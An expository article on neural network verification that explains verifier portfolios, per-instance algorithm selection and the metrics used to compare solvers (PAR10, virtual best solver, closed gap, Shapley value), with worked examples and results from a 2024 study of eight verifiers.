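# Portfolios and per-instance algorithm selection for neural network verifiers

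## Verification queries and the tools that answer them

A neural network verifier takes a trained network and a property the network should have, and tries either to prove that the property holds for every permitted input or to find an input that breaks it. Unlike testing, which checks a finite number of inputs, a proof covers every permitted input, which matters when the network steers an aircraft or a car. The many existing verifiers use different algorithms, and their running times on the same question can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

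Two techniques exploit these differences. A parallel portfolio runs several verifiers on the same question and stops when one returns a result. Per-instance algorithm selection measures some features of the question, predicts which verifier will be fastest, and runs only that one. Both come from older branches of computer science, mainly SAT solving, the search for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. Their usefulness for neural networks depends on how much they improve on the best single verifier given the same amount of computing.

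### What a query is

Take a network that reads a 28 × 28 grey-scale image of a handwritten digit and outputs ten scores, one per digit. The label is the digit with the highest score. Suppose the network labels some image x₀ as a 7, and suppose every pixel, a number between 0 and 1, may move up or down by at most ε = 0.1. Does any image within this range get a label other than 7? König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, writes the property as

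∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⟹ f(x) = f(x₀)

where f is the network and the norm is, in this example, the largest change to any single pixel. This property has the name local robustness, and ε is the perturbation radius. A query is one network together with one property. Other properties have nothing to do with small changes. A collision-avoidance network, for instance, should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead.

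Verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file, both standard formats. VNN-LIB can only express queries about whether an input meeting certain conditions exists, so the person writing the property has to negate it first, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. For the digit, the file contains a lower and an upper bound for each of the 784 pixels, plus the condition that at least one of the nine other scores is at least as high as the score for 7. Newcomers often confuse the two possible answers. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that an input meeting all these conditions exists, so the network violates the property. "Unsat" means that no such input exists, so the property holds.

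*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gave the VNN-LIB format its first formal grammar and semantics, and extended it to properties that involve several networks. It also addressed an old ambiguity over whether queries refer to real or floating-point arithmetic. Networks run in rounded floating-point arithmetic, but many verifiers treat them as exact functions on the real numbers, so a proof may not cover what the deployed network computes. In the new version, verifiers may use real-valued reasoning only if the query explicitly permits it.

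### Soundness, completeness and timeouts

A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it settles every query of the kind it supports. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer. It typically computes a lower bound on some safety margin, such as the score for 7 minus the score for a rival digit. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true margin may still be positive.

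In practice every run has a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it leaves the query undecided. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that complete verifiers with a time limit behave like incomplete ones, except that they can answer more queries given more time. They used a limit of 1,200 seconds. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, lets whoever proposes a set of queries choose the time limits, within a total of six hours per set.

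Soundness is harder to guarantee than the definition suggests. The 2026 competition gave 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers check each claimed violation by running the network on the input given. In earlier years that input could lie slightly outside the permitted range, so "sat" and "unsat" answers to the same query could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output missed its conditions by at most 0.0001, the violation still earned points, but the organisers did not use it as evidence against a tool that had answered "unsat".

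### Why the problem is hard

Most of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A ReLU is called active in the first case and inactive in the second. The rest of such a network is linear.

Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed violation is easy to check, but no known algorithm decides every query in time polynomial in its size. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued for NP-completeness in *Reluplex* by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three true/false terms each, and the task is to make every clause true at once. Each clause becomes a small block of ReLUs that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, and the query is whether the outputs can sum to the number of clauses.

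Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and closed gaps in that proof. Their repair shows that the difficulty lies in choosing whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Once those states are fixed, the network is linear, and only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. The problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

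Many ReLUs stay in the same state for every permitted image. A ReLU is always active if its input cannot go below zero, and always inactive if its input cannot go above zero. The remaining ones are undecided (most papers say "unstable"). With U undecided ReLUs, a verifier that distinguishes the two states may have to solve up to 2^U subproblems, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains, so each ReLU settled in advance halves that maximum.

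### The main families of solvers

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses an example network small enough to work through by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from −2 to 2. Two ReLUs compute a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), and the output is y = −a − b. The property to verify is y > −5, which holds because y = −|x₁ + x₂| is never below −4.

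How quickly a tool can prove this depends on how it computes bounds. Plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 for both a and b, so it can only show y ≥ −8, which is too weak for a proof. If the tool splits both input ranges at zero, interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −4 in each of the four smaller boxes. This completes the proof but requires four subproblems. A tool that instead bounds each undecided ReLU from above by a straight line gets a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2 and b ≤ −(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives y ≥ −4 without splitting.

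Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a logic engine for either/or choices with a specialised procedure for arithmetic. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs them step by step. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU five times. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, all sat, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three in a second each, faster than Reluplex, and timed out on the other five. Marabou later replaced Reluplex.

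Mixed-integer programming (MIP) solvers optimise a linear expression under linear constraints, with the complication that some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues encode an undecided ReLU y = max(x, 0), whose input x lies between l and u, with one binary variable s:

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ x − l·(1 − s), s ∈ {0, 1}

Setting s = 1 forces y = x, and s = 0 forces y = 0. A ReLU needs no binary variable if the bounds l and u already decide which case applies, so it helps to compute tight bounds before the search begins. On one digit classifier, the mean time per image was 3.5 seconds when Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds over only the permitted neighbourhood, and 58 seconds when they computed them over all possible images.

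Branch and bound computes a quick-to-compute lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the property is verified. If not, the algorithm splits the problem in two, often by making one undecided ReLU active in one half and inactive in the other, and bounds each half, discarding any part whose bound is positive. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and other earlier methods are special cases of this scheme. Older versions solved a linear program for every bound, which is accurate but slow and hard to run on a graphics processor (GPU). Carrying straight-line bounds backwards through the layers suits a GPU far better, but the early methods of this kind could not account for the splits already made. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Beta-CROWN* by adding an adjustable multiplier for each split, and measured speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch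 and bound with linear programs. Their method became part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2021 and 2026.

Set propagation pushes the whole set of permitted inputs through the network, layer by layer, to obtain a shape that contains every reachable output. If the shape does not touch the forbidden region, the property holds. A loose shape can overlap that region even though no real output lies there, and the tool then has to refine the shape or split the set. CORA and PyRAT run on a GPU and use zonotopes, which are symmetric about a centre and take little computation to push through a layer. nnenum runs on CPUs and uses star sets, which need not be symmetric and fit more closely but require linear programs.

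Adversarial attacks search for violations but cannot prove that none exist. They start from a permitted input and change it in whichever direction most reduces the margin, aiming to push it below zero. Finding a violation settles the query as sat, often very quickly. In experiments by Tjeng and colleagues on one digit classifier at a radius of 0.4, the most common attack, projected gradient descent, found violations for 39.2% of test images. The complete verifier found them for 49.0% and proved that the other images had none.

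### Why some queries cost so much more than others

The size of the network is a poor guide to running time. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on several digit classifiers at the same radius, 0.1:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Undecided (mean) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Same architecture, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
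| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |
| Fully connected, trained on attacks | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| Fully connected, trained for provable robustness | 500 | 298 | 312.4 |

The network with 48,064 ReLUs took about a third as long as one with a tenth as many. The number of undecided ReLUs explains much of this, but not the result in the last row. For that network, the verifier could not rule out any rival digits beforehand, while for the others it ruled out three to seven.

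A larger radius around an input can make a property slower to prove because it admits more inputs and leaves more ReLUs undecided. Katz and colleagues checked one input of a collision-avoidance network at five radii, and the property held every time. The proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1.

Solving time also depends on whether a violation exists, because a verifier can stop at the first violation it finds but has to cover every case to prove that there is none. For another input of the same network, Reluplex took 609 seconds to prove that there was no violation at radius 0.025, but only 24 seconds to find one at radius 0.05. Queries near the largest safe radius therefore tend to be the slowest. Finding a violation can also take a long time. For one property of these networks, Reluplex needed 11 hours to produce a counterexample.

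Finally, a tool may not support the network at all. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) examined five CPU-based verifiers, three of which accepted only ReLU networks. Only Marabou handled max-pooling, a common layer that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, and only VeriNet handled the smooth tanh function. Support has since widened, and α,β-CROWN now covers recurrent networks and transformers, but Bright, introduced in 2026, accepts only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks.

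### Configurations and the use of several processors

Most verifiers have dozens of adjustable parameters, such as the rule for choosing which ReLU to split next and how much effort to spend tightening each bound. Tools that call a MIP solver also have that solver's parameters. A configuration is one complete setting of all these parameters. Two configurations of the same program can behave as differently as two programs, so portfolio researchers treat each configuration as a separate algorithm. A portfolio may therefore consist of a single verifier in four configurations.

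A user with many processor cores can split a single query into parts that run on different cores, or run many queries at once, one per core. Branch and bound and star-set methods allow the splitting with almost no extra work. Checking a network on a whole test set takes thousands of independent queries, and Tjeng and colleagues checked 10,000 images in about ten hours on eight processors. König and colleagues suggest that running one query per core may be more efficient than giving all cores to each query in turn. A GPU verifier, by contrast, uses the whole GPU for a single query.

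A parallel portfolio gives the same undivided query to different solvers and discards the work of all but the first to finish. The cores it uses could have been working on other queries, so beating a single solver on one core is not enough to justify running a portfolio on eight.

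## Measuring what several solvers gain over one

Whether a combination of solvers is worth its cost depends on the measure, and two reasonable measures can rank the same tools in opposite orders. The usual ones come from SAT solving and from constraint solving, the search for values that satisfy a list of restrictions. A small invented example is enough to calculate all of them by hand. Three solvers, A, B and C, try the same five queries with a cutoff of 100 seconds:

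| Running time (s) | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Query 5 | Solved | PAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | timeout | 5 | timeout | 3 | 407 |
| B | 40 | timeout | 30 | 10 | timeout | 3 | 416 |
| C | 50 | 60 | timeout | timeout | timeout | 2 | 622 |
| Virtual best solver | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5 | timeout | 4 | 213 |

The example assumes that every answer is correct. With real verifiers, someone has to check this first, because a quick but wrong "holds" would improve a tool's score on every measure below.

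### Counting timeouts: PAR10

The simplest measure is the number of solved queries. A and B tie at three, although A is faster on both of the queries that they have in common. Averaging the running times would bring in speed, but then a timeout needs a number too, and nobody knows whether the unfinished run needed one more second or another year. PAR10 (penalised average runtime) sets it at ten times the cutoff. For a solver s, n queries and a cutoff τ,

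PAR10(s) = (1/n) · Σ_q p(s, q)

where p(s, q) is the running time of s on query q if s finishes in time, and 10τ if it does not. A therefore scores (10 + 20 + 1,000 + 5 + 1,000) / 5 = 407 seconds, B scores (40 + 1,000 + 30 + 10 + 1,000) / 5 = 416, and C scores (50 + 60 + 3 · 1,000) / 5 = 622. Lower is better.

Timeouts make up 400 of A's 407 seconds. Solving instantly the three queries it already solves would lower A's score only to 400, while solving query 3 in 99 seconds, just before the cutoff, would lower it to about 227. In practice, PAR10 is close to a count of timeouts, and speed matters mainly between solvers that time out equally often, like A and B.

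The factor of ten is a convention. SAT competitions use a factor of two (PAR2), under which A scores 87 and B 96. König and colleagues, comparing verifiers, counted an unfinished run as the cutoff itself, 3,600 seconds. Without a penalty, A's late answer to query 3 would improve its average by only 0.2 seconds. The penalty also grows with the cutoff. Under PAR10, a timeout counts as 1,000 seconds in the example, but would count as 36,000 with a one-hour cutoff. Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2023), in *On the Evaluation of (Meta-)solver Approaches*, therefore recommend rescaling PAR scores before comparing them across sets of queries with different cutoffs.

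### The single best solver and the virtual best solver

The single best solver is the one with the lowest average over the whole set:

SBS = argmin_s PAR10(s)

In the example this is A. It is the natural baseline, since a user can have this performance without combining anything. The virtual best solver, at the other extreme, has the lowest value on each query separately:

p(VBS, q) = min_s p(s, q)

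Its times are 10, 20, 30 and 5 seconds, plus one timeout, which gives (65 + 1,000) / 5 = 213. It is like a selector that always picks the fastest solver, or a parallel run of all the solvers in which none slows the others down. C is never the fastest, so A and B are enough to reach 213, though running them in parallel takes two processor cores.

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2012) point out in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* that the virtual best solver cannot be used on a new query, because one learns which solver it would pick only after running all of them. It also spends no time choosing, whereas a real selector has to calculate features first. On industrial SAT queries, some features can take more than half of the time allowed, according to Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018) in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*.

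Suppose a selector always picks the right solver in the example but needs 60 seconds per query to calculate its features. It still solves four queries, and its PAR10 is 261, much better than A's. If the features take 75 seconds, B no longer has time to finish query 3. PAR10 rises to 452, and the user would do better to run A every time. A wide gap between the single best and the virtual best solver therefore shows how much room there is for improvement, but not whether a selector can achieve it. For example, *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification* (Kareem, 2023) found that features of the MIP problem were not enough to pick the best solver configuration.

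The size of the gap also depends on how one treats queries that no solver solves. In the example, the ratio of the two scores is 407 / 213, or about 1.9. Without the unsolved query 5, it is 259 / 16, or about 16. Lindauer and colleagues leave such queries out, and the ratios they report range from 11 to 265 across the eight running-time data sets in their 2017 competition, which covered SAT and several related problems.

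#### Which queries determine the baseline

Researchers usually train a selector on some queries and test it on others, and the single best solver can differ between the two sets. Suppose queries 3 and 4 are for training and queries 1, 2 and 5 for testing. B is better than A on the training queries (20 against 502.5), so B becomes the baseline. On the test queries, B scores 680 and A scores 343, which equals the virtual best score. Always running A would then look like perfect selection. If the baseline were chosen on the test queries, it would be A, and there would be no gap between the baseline and the virtual best.

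Lindauer and colleagues define the single best solver as the one that performs best on the training queries, whose results are all a user could know in advance. Amadini and colleagues note, however, that the 2015 algorithm selection competition used both training and test queries to choose it, and that the 2017 competition first used the test queries and later corrected its results to use the training queries.

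#### Solvers that make random choices

Many solvers make random choices, so their running time changes from one run to the next. The usual way to calculate the virtual best solver's running time is to run each solver once on each instance and take the shortest time. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, showed that this overestimates how well a perfect selector could perform.

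Their extreme case is a set of identical copies of one solver. Suppose its running time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 700 seconds. The shortest of ten runs then takes 70 seconds on average, so the virtual best solver seems ten times as fast as any copy. A selector has to commit to one copy and will wait 700 seconds on average. Ten copies run in parallel, each with its own random seed, would finish in 70 seconds on average. For randomised solvers, the virtual best solver can therefore match the running time of a parallel portfolio while overstating what a selector can achieve.

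Cameron and colleagues measured this effect on real solvers by running 21 randomised SAT solvers 50 times each on 50 queries from the random track of the SAT competitions. The virtual best solver had a PAR10 of 5,961 seconds when calculated from single runs, and 8,367 when they chose, for each query, the solver with the best average over its 50 runs. The single best solver scored 21,350, so about 15% of the gap calculated from single runs was due to chance. This error could only be small on most industrial SAT queries, because randomised solvers were rarely the fastest on them.

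### The closed gap

The closed gap places a selector on a scale between the two baselines. If m is the PAR10 score,

closed gap = (m_SBS − m_selector) / (m_SBS − m_VBS)

A selector gets 1 if it is as good as the virtual best solver, 0 if it is only as good as the single best solver, and a negative number if it is worse than the single best. Lindauer and colleagues instead report the remaining gap, which is one minus this value, so 0 is perfect in their tables. The winner of their 2017 competition had a remaining gap of 0.38, which means it closed 62% of the gap. Query 5 has no effect here because it adds the same amount to every score, which cancels out.

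Suppose a selector picks the fastest solver on every query except query 2, where it picks B. Its times are 10, timeout, 30, 5 and timeout, so its PAR10 is 2,045 / 5 = 409. The closed gap is (407 − 409) / (407 − 213) = −2 / 194, or about −0.01. The one wrong choice makes the selector slightly worse than running A every time.

Not every mistake loses this much time. If the selector had picked B on query 1 instead, it would have lost 30 seconds and still closed 97% of the gap. Picking C on query 2 would have lost only 40 seconds. The misclassification penalty, which *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?* uses alongside PAR10, is the difference between the chosen solver's score and the best solver's score on the same query. With timeouts counted as in PAR10, B's penalty on query 2 is 980 seconds. Lindauer and colleagues say that algorithm selection differs from ordinary classification because the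 choice hardly matters when all solvers take about equally long but matters enormously when all but one time out. The share of queries on which a selector picks the fastest solver is therefore a poor measure of its value.

The closed gap has an upper limit but no lower one, and it can become very negative when the single best and virtual best solvers perform almost equally, because it divides by the difference between them. Amadini and colleagues tested selectors on 15 collections of queries. In one of them, on the travelling salesman problem, the single best solver already solved 99.65% of the queries that the virtual best solver did. A selector called RF, which uses a random forest to predict the best solver, solved more than 90% of the queries in this collection but got a closed gap of −19.16. Its average over all 15 collections was −1.21. Without this collection, it would have been about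 0.07.

To limit how negative a score can get, they suggest dividing negative results by the larger distance from the virtual best to the "virtual worst" solver, which matches the slowest solver on each query. No selector can then score below −1. In the example, the virtual worst solver has a PAR10 of 810, and the selector with the mistake on query 2 would score −2 / 597, or about −0.003.

#### When the ranking turns around

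RF had the worst average closed gap of the selectors that Amadini and colleagues examined, and a selector called ASAP had the best, 0.62. When they scored the selectors by the rules of the MiniZinc Challenge, a competition for constraint solvers, RF came first and ASAP last. These rules compare every pair of tools on every query. If both tools solve the query, they split one point, and the faster tool gets the larger share.

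RF was faster than ASAP on 11,983 queries and slower on 3,618, but RF's wins were often on easy queries, and ASAP solved more queries overall. The MiniZinc rules use only the ratio of the times, so a tool that takes 3 seconds against another's 9 gets 0.75 of the point, as it would for 300 seconds against 900. Amadini and colleagues think it is fair to call ASAP the better solver. Their case is convincing for verification, where an extra proof usually matters more than a few seconds saved on an easy query, though someone who runs thousands of easy queries might reasonably disagree.

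### Marginal contribution

The closed gap measures the performance of a whole combination of solvers, but not which solvers belong in it. A solver's own score is a poor guide to that. Xu and colleagues describe two hypothetical SAT solvers. One slightly improves a successful older program and does well on average. The other uses a radically new method that fails on most queries but solves some that no other tool can. The improved program might win a medal while adding almost nothing to what people could already solve.

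Marginal contribution measures what a set of solvers V would lose without a particular member v:

MC(v) = solved(V) − solved(V without v)

Here solved(V) is the number of queries that at least one solver in V settles. In the example, the three solvers together settle four queries.

- Without A, B settles queries 1, 3 and 4 and C settles query 2. That is still four, so A's marginal contribution is 0.
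- Without B, nobody settles query 3, so B's marginal contribution is 1.
- Without C, A and B settle all four, so C's marginal contribution is 0.

A is the single best solver by PAR10, but its marginal contribution is zero because the others cover everything it solves. B covers queries 1 and 4, and C covers query 2. Without C, the weakest solver in the set, A would be the only one to solve query 2, and its marginal contribution would be 1.

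A solver that scores zero can still be useful. A and C both score zero, and dropping either one loses nothing, but dropping both leaves only B, which solves three queries.

Amadini and colleagues describe a starker case with 100 queries. One tool solves only the first query, in 200 seconds, and another solves the other 99 in one second each. The second is obviously more useful. But if an identical copy of the second tool is added, removing either copy changes nothing, so both have a marginal contribution of zero, and the tool that solves a single query ranks highest.

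Counting solved queries also leaves out speed. Removing A raises the virtual best PAR10 score from 213 to 228 seconds, so A does contribute 15 seconds. B contributes 194 seconds because query 3 times out without it, and C contributes nothing.

Competitions have tried to reward unusual strengths directly. The 2007 SAT competition gave extra credit for queries that few other solvers solved. The solver TTS won a silver medal for solving 12 queries that no other entrant could. It solved only 39 queries in total, while MiniSat, which won bronze, solved 72. The organisers dropped this scoring before the 2009 competition.

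Xu and colleagues preferred to measure marginal contribution using a working selector. They built SATzilla with and without each solver and compared the percentage of queries solved. The result includes the selector's mistakes, so a solver gets credit only if the selector can predict when to use it. But this requires a good selector and features that predict every solver's performance. Dang (2022), in *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results*, notes that such features are well established for SAT but may not exist for a new kind of problem, and so bases the analysis on the virtual best solver.

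### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the earnings of a group among its members. Rahwan and Michalak (2013) proposed it for algorithm portfolios, and Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, developed the idea and applied it to the SAT competitions. Imagine that the solvers join a portfolio one after another, and credit each with the number of queries it adds to those already solved. The Shapley value of a solver is its average credit over all possible joining orders:

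φ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ_π [solved(P ∪ {v}) − solved(P)]

Here n is the number of solvers, π runs through the n! joining orders, and P is the set of solvers that joined before v in the order π. With three solvers there are six orders:

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
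| C, B, A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.33 | 1.83 | 0.83 |

The Shapley value averages a solver's credit over every order in which the solvers could join the portfolio. A solver that joins first gets credit for every query it solves, and one that joins last gets only its marginal contribution. B now ranks above A because only B solves query 3, and A no longer gets zero just because C is present.

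A quicker way to get the same numbers is to give each solver 1/k for every query it can solve, where k is the number of solvers that can solve that query. This works because, in any given order, only the first of those k solvers to join gets the credit, and each is equally likely to be first. A gets 1/3 for query 1 and 1/2 each for queries 2 and 4, which makes 1.33. B gets 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 1.83, and C gets 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83.

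The three values sum to 4, the number of queries the solvers solve between them, and Shapley values always sum to the performance of the full portfolio. Fréchette and colleagues list this as one of four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination. The second is that a solver that adds nothing to any portfolio gets zero. The third is that two solvers that add the same to every portfolio get the same value. The fourth is that when two performance measures are added together, their Shapley values add up as well, so one can calculate the values query by query. Without such a shortcut, the work would double with each extra solver, and the 32 solvers in one track of the 2014 SAT competition would have required evaluating more than four billion subsets.

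Their results from the SAT competitions show how much the choice of measure matters with real solvers:

- In the 2014 track for hand-crafted problems, SparrowToRiss solved 206 queries, two fewer than the leader. It had the highest Shapley value of all 33 solvers, and yet every query it solved was also solved by some other entrant, so its marginal contribution was practically zero.
- Two versions of a solver called Riss performed identically in the same track. Each had a marginal contribution of zero and a Shapley value of 6.9.
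- In the 2013 track for problems from applications, minipure solved 156 queries, against 231 for the leader, and came third from last. By Shapley value it was second of 28.

König and colleagues have since calculated Shapley values for neural network verifiers, also from the number of solved queries.

A count of solved queries still ignores speed, however one averages it. A and C each get half a point for query 2, although A takes 20 seconds and C takes 60. Fréchette and colleagues therefore add a bonus to every solved query, (τ − t) / (n_q · τ · n_s + 1), where t is the running time, n_q the number of queries and n_s the number of solvers. The bonuses sum to less than one solved query, so speed can only break ties. A's bonus for query 2 is 80 / 1,501, about 0.05, and C's is half of that.

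A high Shapley value is not enough reason to include a solver in a portfolio. In the example, C has a Shapley value of 0.83 but adds nothing to a portfolio that already contains A and B. Fréchette and colleagues also note that a selector may be unable to exploit a solver with a positive Shapley value, and that a useless solver does no harm if the selector reliably avoids it.

Dang instead searches for the best set of each size directly. In the example, A and B form the smallest set that matches the virtual best solver. OR-Tools won the 2021 MiniZinc Challenge category that lets solvers search however they like, and alone it reached 49.8% of the performance of the virtual best solver over all entrants. Its best partner was Yuck, which had finished second to last, and together they reached 62.0%. A year earlier, the best partner was the fourth-placed solver, flatzingo, which raised the figure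 from 59.7% to 71.7%.

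## How far neural network verifiers complement one another

A portfolio or a selector can help only if different verifiers do best on different queries. König and colleagues tested this in 2024 with eight complete verifiers and 79 image classifiers, many more networks than such comparisons usually include. No tool was best on every query, but together they solved only a few per cent more queries than the best one alone. Many of the differences between tools arose because some tools could not process certain networks at all.

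### The 2024 comparison

Of the 79 networks, 41 classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 38 classify small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. König and colleagues took them from the public repositories of earlier verification papers, so they vary in size, layer types and training method. For each network, they picked 100 images and asked whether the network was robust around each image at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, which makes 71,100 queries. Most of their analysis concerns the 7,900 queries at radius 0.012.

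Each verifier had to be complete, and had to have either finished in the top five of the 2021 or 2022 competition or worked with DNNV, which translates a query into the input format of each verifier it supports. Five of the eight run on CPUs: the SMT solver Marabou, the star-set tool nnenum, Bunel and colleagues' branch-and-bound method BaBSB, Neurify and VeriNet. Neurify passes intervals through the network, with bounds that are formulas in the inputs, and uses gradients to decide where to refine them. VeriNet uses similar intervals and also uses gradients to search for violations.

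The other three run on GPUs. BaDNB is a branch-and-bound method with a bounding step redesigned for parallel hardware. β-CROWN is an early release of α,β-CROWN. MN-BaB adds constraints that link several ReLUs at once.

Every run had a cutoff of 3,600 seconds and used the tool's default settings, as most users would. Each CPU run got one core and 3 GB of memory, and each GPU run got one graphics card with 11 GB. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year. They grew out of a smaller study. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, a 2023 workshop paper by König, Bosman and colleagues, covered only the five CPU tools at radius 0.012 and reported the same counts.

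Fifty of the networks, 25 per dataset, use ReLUs and no max-pooling, which gives 2,500 queries for each dataset. At radius 0.012, the results were:

| Verifier | MNIST solved | MNIST, no other tool | MNIST Shapley | CIFAR solved | CIFAR, no other tool | CIFAR Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
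| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |
| β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |

The "no other tool" columns give the marginal contribution. König and colleagues calculated this and the Shapley value separately for CPU and GPU tools, so "no other tool" means no other tool on the same kind of hardware.

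### Different winners, similar totals

The tools differ in which queries they solve. Only 42 MNIST queries were solved by all five CPU tools, and no CIFAR query was. nnenum solved nearly as many MNIST queries as VeriNet but fewer CIFAR queries than any other tool. König and colleagues compared the running times of BaDNB and β-CROWN on CIFAR and found that each was much faster than the other on some queries.

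The tool that solves the most queries can add nothing to a portfolio. β-CROWN solved the most MNIST queries of the three GPU tools, but at least one of BaDNB and MN-BaB also solved each of them, so β-CROWN's marginal contribution is zero. BaDNB and MN-BaB solved 61 queries that β-CROWN did not. MN-BaB alone solved 18 of these, BaDNB alone solved 8, and both solved 35.

How many more queries the tools solve together is a separate matter:

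| Tools and dataset | Best tool, radius 0.012 | All tools, radius 0.012 | Gain | Best tool, nine radii | All tools, nine radii | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, MNIST | 1,799 | 1,913 | 6.3% | 15,800 | 17,324 | 9.6% |
| CPU, CIFAR | 915 | 972 | 6.2% | 8,173 | 8,828 | 8.0% |
| GPU, MNIST | 2,247 | 2,308 | 2.7% | 18,955 | 19,758 | 4.2% |
| GPU, CIFAR | 2,332 | 2,364 | 1.4% | 21,438 | 21,745 | 1.4% |

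The totals for nine radii are sums of the published Shapley values, so rounding may put them off by one or two queries.

König and colleagues describe each CPU tool as solving a sizeable share of the MNIST queries that no other tool could solve. They base this on relative marginal contribution, which is a tool's marginal contribution divided by the sum over all tools, and which ranges from 0.16 to 0.25 here. But each tool was the only one to solve just 16 to 26 of the 2,500 queries, or about 1% at most.

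The totals in the table are also what a perfect selector would achieve, because each tool had the full hour. Running all five CPU tools in parallel would use up to five hours of CPU time on a query, compared with one hour for VeriNet alone. König and colleagues therefore also looked at pairs of tools with 1,800 seconds each, the same total CPU time as one tool with 3,600. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 queries, 18 (1%) more than VeriNet alone. On CIFAR, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, which is 48 (5%) more than Neurify alone and nine fewer than all five tools solved with an hour each.

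All these counts assume that the tools' answers are correct. DNNV checks a claimed violation by running the network on it, but nobody checked the proofs. König notes in the 2025 thesis that the true answer is generally unknown and that even leading verifiers sometimes contradict each other. If a tool wrongly reported that a property holds, and no other tool settled that query, the error would look like a unique strength.

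### Choosing one tool per dataset

On GPUs, most of the benefit of perfect selection comes from running β-CROWN on MNIST networks and BaDNB on CIFAR networks, a rule that needs no prediction. The following totals cover the 5,000 ReLU queries at radius 0.012. König and colleagues do not report these totals, which are sums of the counts for the two datasets.

| Way of choosing | GPU tools | CPU tools |
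|---|---|---|
| Best single tool over both datasets | 4,075 (β-CROWN) | 2,640 (VeriNet) |
| Best tool for each dataset | 4,579 | 2,714 |
| Perfect choice for each query | 4,672 | 2,885 |

On GPUs, a perfect selector would solve 597 more queries than β-CROWN, and the rule gains 504 of them, or 84%. A selector could therefore gain that many by learning only to tell digits from photographs. On CPUs, the same kind of rule gains only 74 of 245 queries, or 30%, so the choice of tool has to depend on finer differences between queries.

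The rule looks slightly better than it would in practice because it was chosen and tested on the same queries. On CIFAR, the margin between BaDNB and β-CROWN is 504 queries, too large to be explained by which images König and colleagues picked. The choice of networks matters more, because there are only 25 per dataset, and a tool that cannot process a network loses all 100 queries on it.

### Unsupported networks and errors

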